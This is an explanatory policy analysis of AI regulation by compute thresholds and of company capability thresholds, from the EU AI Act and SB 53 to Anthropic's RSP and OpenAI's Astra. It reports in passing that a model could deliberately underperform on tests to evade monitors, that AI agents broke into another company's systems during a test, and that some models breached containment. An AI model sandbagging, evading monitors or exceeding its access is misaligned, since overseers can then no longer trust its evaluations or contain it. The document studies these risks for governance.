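| Training before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training that went into existing weights, if the developer merges them or starts from them | Training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one |
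| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

### The legal cut-offs

| Rule | Compute cut-off | Other trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | 10²³ | Can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video | Probably a general-purpose model |
| AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | The Commission can designate models on other grounds | Systemic-risk duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million | Basic duties above the compute cut-off; more if revenue is also above $500 million |
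| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports |

The lowest cut-off, 10²³ operations, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. A model below the cut-off is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

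The American laws add a revenue threshold because their heavier duties suit companies with compliance departments. A university or small start-up that trains a very large model is therefore exempt from those duties, though its model may be just as dangerous. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

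The 2026 amendments did not change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold, which still appears in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states on plans to update it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

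The pressure is mostly to raise the threshold, since the systemic-risk tier is for models that match or exceed "the most advanced models", and the Commission says that this level moves as the technology improves. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 (2025). A threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude both. If the second estimate is right, GPT-5 was below California's threshold, despite being far more capable than GPT-4. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer under California's law because of its other models.

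### One model, three companies

Suppose company A trains the 70-billion-parameter model described above, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and publishes its weights. Company B trains it further on legal documents in several languages, using 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Company C starts from B's version, uses another 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train it to write software, and sells the result under its own name. Together, the three companies have used 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations.

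B and C do not need to be very large. Each step would take about 1.1 million H100-hours, or about $2.2 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

C's model seems to belong in the systemic-risk tier. Article 51 refers to "the cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training and does not limit the sum to one company. In the Commission's view, a developer that starts from existing weights should include the compute used to produce them. The total is therefore above 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

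It is much harder to say who owes the duties. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. B used 32% of A's training compute, which is just under a third. C is also under a third, having used 24% of the compute behind B's version, or 32% if "original" still means A's model.

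A is also an unlikely candidate. The Commission regards later training as part of the same model's life only if it is done by the original provider or on its behalf, and A may never have heard of C. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original provider remains responsible for modifications below a third, because the guidelines name nobody else. Here, that would give A systemic-risk duties for a model it didn't finish or sell.

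The same training can lead to different duties depending on who does it and what they know.

| Who adds the two later steps | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A, or a contractor working for A | A must notify the Commission and take on systemic-risk duties |
| One outside company, in two steps | Unclear, because the guidelines do not say whether its steps add up; together they would be 63% of the original |
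| B and C, who both know the earlier figures | Neither passes a third, so nobody clearly owes the systemic-risk duties |
| B and C, who can neither find out nor estimate the earlier figures | Both become providers with at least the ordinary duties |

The last row follows from a fallback rule. If a company cannot know or estimate the original figure, and the original model is below the systemic-risk tier, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a threshold of a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². B and C would each exceed that by a factor of sixty. A company that cannot determine the original figure can therefore end up with more duties than one that has read A's technical report. This gives companies a reason to find out the figure, but it also means that B's legal position can depend on whether A publishes the number of training tokens.

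An earlier draft of the guidelines would have covered C, but the final version does not contain the rule. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) proposed two ways in which a modifier could become the provider of a model with systemic risk. One applied if the original model was below the tier, the modifier knew or should have known its training compute, and the original training and the modification together used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks, since the first provider had no duty to do so, as in C's case.

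The draft was also stricter about ordinary duties. It set a fixed cut-off for modifications of about 3 × 10²¹, which B and C would both have far exceeded. The European Commission now prefers a relative cut-off because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A relative cut-off is reasonable for a single modification but works badly for a series, because each new developer can use up to a third of a growing total.

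The Commission could still argue that C is responsible. The one-third test is only indicative, and C's training took the model over a threshold set in the Act itself. C also sells the model under its own name, which Orrick mentions as a possible reason to treat a modifier as the provider. But C could point out that the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. It could add that its model is nowhere near the most advanced. C is the most sensible choice because it is the only one of the three companies that can test the finished model before selling it. A court might agree, but a company that read the guidelines in good faith could easily conclude that nobody owed the duties.

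California's SB 53 deals with sums more directly. The compute it counts for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If all the numbers in the example were ten times larger, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶, and C would probably be a frontier developer. It is less clear whether B's share counts, because the law mentions the original run and the developer's own changes but not changes someone else made in between.

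A sum rule has a drawback too. If A's model had used 9.99 × 10²⁴ operations, a small firm could take it past the cut-off with about $11,000 of fine-tuning, at the same rental price, and become responsible for large-scale risk assessments. A better rule might also require a minimum contribution, such as 5% or 10% of the cut-off, so that it covered C but not the small firm.

### Capability gains that barely move the count

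The example assumes that each step adds a lot of compute, but a developer can greatly improve a model while adding little. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published results on techniques such as better prompting, tool use and fine-tuning. They converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to have the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

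On a test where a technique improved performance as much as five times the training compute would, A's model would perform as if its training had used 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This conversion is rough, because a gain on one test may not carry over to others, and two techniques that each give a fivefold gain may not give a twenty-five-fold gain together.

In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek applied this method to DeepSeek-V3 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), mainly rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that this took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for the original model. An outside company that did the same would have used about 4% of the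 original's chip-hours, far below a third.

These gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Models may not improve as much at giving legal advice or counselling. But programming skill matters for cyberattacks, one of the risks the systemic-risk tier is meant to cover.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, and it reached 72.6% on the same competition. A model of that size reached only 47.0% when they applied reinforcement learning to it directly. The distilled model benefited from the training already done on R1.

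Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) needed even less in *s1*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 57%, but that is only nine more correct answers out of 30, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, they performed about 10¹⁹ operations. A third of the original model's training compute would be roughly 100,000 times as much.

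Under the Commission's guidelines, a distilled model's training-compute total need not include the training of its parent model. Suppose a company generates a trillion tokens of private data with a 400-billion-parameter model whose training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the cut-off. Generating the data takes about 8 × 10²³ operations, which count toward the total. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that data and four trillion other tokens adds 9 × 10²³. The new model's total is therefore 1.7 × 10²⁴, about a sixth of the 10²⁵ cut-off.

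The exclusion makes sense because, if a parent model's training compute counted, every small model distilled from a large one would be in the systemic-risk tier, even one that could only summarise emails on a phone. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a distilled version of a frontier model only if the compute for the distilled version cost more than $5 million. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

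**Longer reasoning.** A finished model can often do better if it spends more time on each problem. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles that require finding a rule from a few examples. The model solved 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute. Both tests used the same weights, so the model's training compute did not change.

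*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on compute used at run time. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that can reason at length or try many times. The extra attempts can be expensive, as the o3 result shows, so a government could afford them but a criminal with a small budget might not.

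In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% by itself on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and 38.6% when it could run code and search the internet. A version in which several copies worked in parallel scored 44.4%. Some of the improvement may have come from finding answers online, which would be little evidence of better reasoning. It would still matter for misuse, since a person looking for dangerous information can use it whether the model remembered it or found it.

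Anthropic found a similar effect that June with a team in which one Claude Opus 4 model directed several smaller Claude Sonnet 4 models. The team did 90% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so part of the improvement may come from more computation rather than teamwork.

### Counting more kinds of compute

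*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time compute in any measure of a model's performance, because developers can trade it against training compute. This is difficult because training happens once, before release, while customers decide afterwards how long a model should reason and how many copies to run. A regulator could ask for the largest amount of run-time compute that the provider's service allows for one task, but there is no such maximum for a model with public weights.

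A separate cut-off for later training would be easier to apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and one of them, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit later training above 10²³ operations as well as total training above 10²⁴. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would have been close to the lower limit, at about 1.2 × 10²³ operations if its chips worked as efficiently as in the original training. The *s1* fine-tuning used thousands of times fewer operations than that limit. A cut-off low enough to include fine-tuning like *s1* would also apply to students and small companies, most of whom make harmless changes.

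*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more general problem, which is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. It quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". These efficiency gains give regulators a reason not to raise the cut-off, whereas the argument about outdated thresholds favours raising it. A higher cut-off would exempt models that are no longer among the most advanced, but some of those models can now do things that only the most advanced could do when legislators chose the 10²⁵ threshold.

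### Is compute good enough as a first screen?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. Like other defenders, they do not claim that compute measures risk accurately. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Annex XIII criteria for designation include test results, the tools a model can use and its number of users, so they cover much of what the compute figure misses.

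This defence works well for the largest developers. Their main models usually cross 10²⁵ during the original training, and the Commission treats everything they do to a model afterwards as part of that model's lifecycle. OpenAI, for example, cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk tier by adding reinforcement learning or better tools instead of more pre-training. It has to keep assessing the model's risks, including those the improvements create.

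A training-compute threshold is a weaker filter for models that start below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such thresholds are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored chip clusters and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distillation and cheap fine-tuning threaten the second condition. The measurements from 2025 mostly cover mathematics and general knowledge rather than weapons or cyberattacks, so they do not prove that this condition has failed. They do show that low training compute is poor evidence that a model is weak, though high compute is still a reasonable ground for closer scrutiny.

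Designation is meant to cover these models, but the Commission first has to notice them. A provider must notify the Commission if its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that threshold, it has to do so only if the model actually has high-impact capabilities, which is the point in dispute. A designated provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. By then, thousands of people may have downloaded the weights, and the Commission cannot recall those copies.

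The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff. The independent scientific panel that can alert the Commission to systemic risks has existed only since June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's November session, covers requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. Both companies are already prominent, and the account mentions no designation of a smaller provider's model.

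Clearer criteria would make designation easier to use and to predict. The Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute figure, although test scores have their own problems. But according to LexisNexis, the Commission moved the systemic-risk criteria down its list for 2026 and kept the review of the compute threshold near the top. If the Commission raises the threshold first, more models will depend on designation before it has decided how to choose which ones to designate.

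## Capability thresholds when tests cannot settle the tier

Developers can count training compute, but it is only loosely related to what a model can do, so the leading AI companies use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. A threshold such as "can help a science graduate make a biological weapon" describes a danger much better than a number of operations does, but it is much harder to check. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to choose a tier for a model without knowing whether it had crossed the threshold.

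### How the companies' policies work

Under these policies, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and says in advance which safeguards it will put in place if a model has it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies had done so by early 2026. The policies are voluntary, although laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish one.

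| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
| Cut-offs | Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds |
| Main areas | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
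| What follows | Company safeguards and public risk reports, plus recommendations for the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Security and deployment safeguards suited to the capability |

OpenAI's High tier is for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and its Critical tier is for models that could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model might do serious damage before anyone outside the company has used it, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

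Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its critical levels to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

These policies give a model a separate tier in each area, and the areas differ between companies. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking ability, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has none. A model that could break into well-protected computers but knew little biology would be in OpenAI's top tier but might not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds.

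### Why tests rule capabilities out more easily than in

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and a quick test covers only a few of them. If a model can't answer basic questions about laboratory methods, it probably can't guide a beginner through the whole process. If it answers them all, it may still be useless to someone whose experiment has failed for reasons that no textbook mentions. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing is weak evidence that it is above.

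Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a new model is above the cut-off. Models above it pass a certain quiz 98% of the time, and models below it pass 60% of the time. The chance that the model is above the cut-off is then:

after a fail: (0.2 × 0.02) ÷ (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4) = about 1%

after a pass: (0.2 × 0.98) ÷ (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.6) = about 29%

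A model that fails the quiz is almost certainly below the cut-off, but one that passes could be on either side. The quiz also becomes less useful as models improve. Once models below the cut-off pass it 95% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a model is above the cut-off only from 20% to about 20.5%.

Failing a test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers did everything they could to help it succeed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to test models without their safety training, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Testers also had to consider tools, expert prompting and further training that a realistic attacker might use. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step.

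A more recent problem is that a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests undetected. OpenAI found no sign that it was more inclined to break safety rules than its predecessor. But if models above the cut-off failed the quiz 20% of the time instead of 2%, whether on purpose or because of poor testing, a model that failed would have an 11% chance of being above the cut-off.

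### When caution is worth its cost

Whether 11% is low enough for the lower tier depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that over-classifying the model costs C and under-classifying it costs k times as much. Let p be the chance that the model is above the cut-off, and count the cost of a correct classification as zero. The expected costs are:

higher tier: (1 − p) × C

lower tier: p × k × C

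The higher tier is the cheaper choice when p × k is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If under-classifying a system is nine times as bad as over-classifying it, k is 9 and the company should use the higher tier once the chance that the system belongs there exceeds 10%. At 12%, for example, the expected loss is 0.88C in the higher tier and 1.08C in the lower one, where C is the loss from over-classifying. The cut-off is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad and 1% if under-classifying is 99 times as bad.

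With k at 9, the model in the earlier example starts in the higher tier because its chance of being above the cut-off is 20%. In practice, the test serves to release models from that tier. Passing the quiz keeps the model there, while failing moves it down only if the testing was good enough to lower the chance to 1% rather than 11%.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a similar rule in words rather than as a percentage. A model stayed in the lower tier only if Anthropic could show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed the threshold. The company expected that it might spend a substantial period unable to show either that its models were close to a threshold or that they were unlikely to reach it.

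The formula assumes that safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only half, the benefit of using them is smaller, and with k at 9 the cut-off rises from 10% to about 18%. People will also dispute the value of k. Someone who compares a delayed product with a pandemic might set k in the thousands, which would put almost every capable model in the higher tier. The tiers would then no longer help a company decide where to concentrate its effort.

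### Safeguards without proof in 2025

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its models were at ASL-2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. These included filters to block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and security strong enough to stop most criminals from stealing the model's weights. The relevant threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

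Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 protections. It had started work on them before it had a model that might need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but it expected that later models might.

Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. But the company could still sell the model, and most customers never ask about weapons. The possible harm was so much larger than this burden that even a modest chance that Opus 4 was above the threshold could justify the upgrade.

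OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025. In the system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety testing, it said it would treat the version that reasons before answering as High in biology and chemistry. Its threshold for High was that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model could do so, and described the decision as a precaution.

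OpenAI placed the same model below High in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a version for programming, and OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. The name "GPT-5" covered models in different cybersecurity tiers, so a customer who knew only the name could not tell which safeguards applied.

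### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The following summer, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, its top tier, for Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

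Before it had an answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its work as an agent, including during training and testing.

Waiting for the results before adding safeguards would have been risky because a test of hacking ability can itself cause harm, and the most dangerous tests would have run without those safeguards. In an earlier incident, AI agents taking such a test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to improve security.

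On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a test that used known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have contained the answers, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and showed that an attacker could use them.

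In this case, unusually, tests showed that a model had the capability. Experts can let a model attack real software in an isolated environment and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot safely or ethically give a beginner a model and wait to see if a biological weapon results. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the detailed evidence it published covered browsers and an operating system.

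OpenAI said that Astra could do these things "with the right tools and access". Its published results came from a configuration for approved cybersecurity work, not from the product ordinary customers use. The Critical label therefore applies to the model combined with certain tools and permissions. Without them, the same weights might lack the capabilities that put Astra in the top tier.

Classifying a model by its most capable configuration makes sense, because someone could steal the weights or find a way around the restrictions. But testers can only try the tools they have. Someone may later build better tools for a model that is now below a threshold, a weakness much like that of compute thresholds.

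OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. Its framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that they did. When tested with attempts to get round its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automatic filters, account monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced features, would have to stop the remaining 8.5%.

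Classifying Astra as Critical meant that OpenAI needed very strong safeguards. The company still had to decide whether its existing safeguards were strong enough, and that decision was also uncertain.

OpenAI applied the cautious rule well in the 25 days between the warning and the designation. It delayed parts of its work, but could have relaxed the controls if the tests had shown that the model fell below the threshold. Caution is much less burdensome when it is temporary, so the rule justifies it even at a lower probability that the model meets the threshold.

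### The zone of ambiguity

In biology, the uncertainty has lasted much longer. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and described a "zone of ambiguity" between clearly safe and clearly dangerous models. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high.

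Anthropic also supported a large trial in a working laboratory. Such trials resemble the real danger more closely than a quiz does, but the results were still ambiguous. They also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, and the findings may not apply to those models.

The same problem arose with AI research. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model crossed one threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who worked remotely. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic kept the model in the lower tier but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was part of what the higher tier required.

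Treating a model as though it has crossed a threshold is much harder when the next tier is very expensive. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, the 2025 policy required at least enough security to stop governments from stealing the weights. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that RAND's highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable governments, was "currently not possible". A company that applies the cautious rule at that level may therefore be required to provide safeguards it cannot build, even though the model may not need them.

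If more expensive safeguards make over-classifying nine times as costly while the possible harm stays the same, k falls from 9 to 1. The company should then use the higher tier only if the system's chance of being above the cut-off exceeds 50%. A policy can therefore become much less cautious at the higher levels, even if the company is just as worried about the harm.

### Anthropic's rewrite and its critics

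Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. The old version set out rising levels of safeguards for two steps beyond its current models. The new version covers only the next step, and it requires a strong argument that the risk is low instead of fixed lists of future safeguards. Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for its existing protections.

Anthropic also separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still commits to its ASL-3 protections, but security against governments is now an industry recommendation that it does not promise to follow alone. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to restricting release and further training if it could not provide the necessary safeguards. Under the new one, it promises delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors with a model that crosses the AI research threshold.

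Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a risk report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. (A later section considers such reports as an alternative to tiers.) METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the first report's section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the models, and METR criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions.

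Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real but worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while defending a release would attract less attention.

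Williams and Freund also object that companies that copied Anthropic's original policy may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

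Their overall view became more positive as they studied the policy. The old promise had always had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without comparable safeguards. So they prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it might not keep.

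Anthropic also argues that its tiers gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. That incentive could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

The formula helps explain this incentive too. Because a company bears little of the harm from under-classification, k might be 9 for society but only 1 for the company. At a 30% chance of being above the cut-off, society would be better off with the higher tier and the company with the lower one. The company could justify the lower tier without lying if it kept finding the evidence inconclusive, which is easy in a zone of ambiguity.

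Lighter duties reduce that temptation, but if a company can declare a threshold met and carry on much as before, the public gets better information and less protection. Lighter duties are still an improvement if outsiders use the information to demand safeguards. Expecting them to do so was optimistic, given that Anthropic itself wrote in February that government action on AI safety had been slow.

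### The AI-acceleration threshold

Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold for AI research several times as its models got closer to it. This shows how hard it can be to define a cut-off, even before anyone tries to measure it.

| Version | Cut-off for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Automating an entry-level researcher's work; separately, dramatically accelerating the growth of AI capabilities |
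| 3.0 (February 2026) | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, but clearly about progress in capabilities, not about researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Doubled progress, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further; or models that could replace all research staff at competitive cost |

In the current version, doubled progress means as much improvement in one year as Anthropic would otherwise see in two. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and make their methods three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as nine times as much compute. Two normal years would then have the same effect as 81 times as much compute (9 × 9), and doubled progress would mean achieving that in one year.

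Doubling researchers' productivity would not achieve this, because they also need computers for their experiments and some progress comes from larger training runs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of researchers' effective labour. If AI let everyone at a company work three times as fast, its methods would improve about 1.7 times as fast, and its overall progress would speed up by less than that. The company would be well above a threshold based on productivity but below Anthropic's.

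The July revision also excluded from the threshold the case where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays the same because other sources of progress dry up. Anthropic made this choice because it wants to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. The choice is reasonable, but it means that a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research and still be in the lower tier.

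### Just under a factor of two

The first public dispute over the revised threshold was about Anthropic's models from July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Researchers who leaned that way could still have put the chance of a crossing at 30% or 40%, and at those odds the cautious rule, with k at 9, would have required the higher tier.

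On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

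The cut-off of 2 is inside that interval, just above the central estimate. Treating the interval as a probability distribution gives a roughly 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. More data might narrow the interval, but the answer also depends on what METR counts. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

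Outsiders cannot settle the question because they lack most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed this evidence, which Anthropic said could help other AI developers move faster. METR's and Anthropic's researchers saw the evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the removed material, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

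### Meeting a threshold on expected progress

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a document for investors, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It had said on 2 November, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next amendment, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based its declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

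The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" doubled progress. Including expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, so they show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

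Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were also among the material that METR could not publish. A company that places itself in a higher tier has little reason to exaggerate its forecasts. The difficulty of checking them would matter much more if a company used private forecasts to argue that it was still below a threshold.

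The declaration fits Anthropic's claim that lighter duties make a company more willing to say it has crossed a threshold. But it is only one case, and there are other explanations. METR had just published a study that made a denial difficult, and a company that sells shares can face legal claims if it hides an important risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

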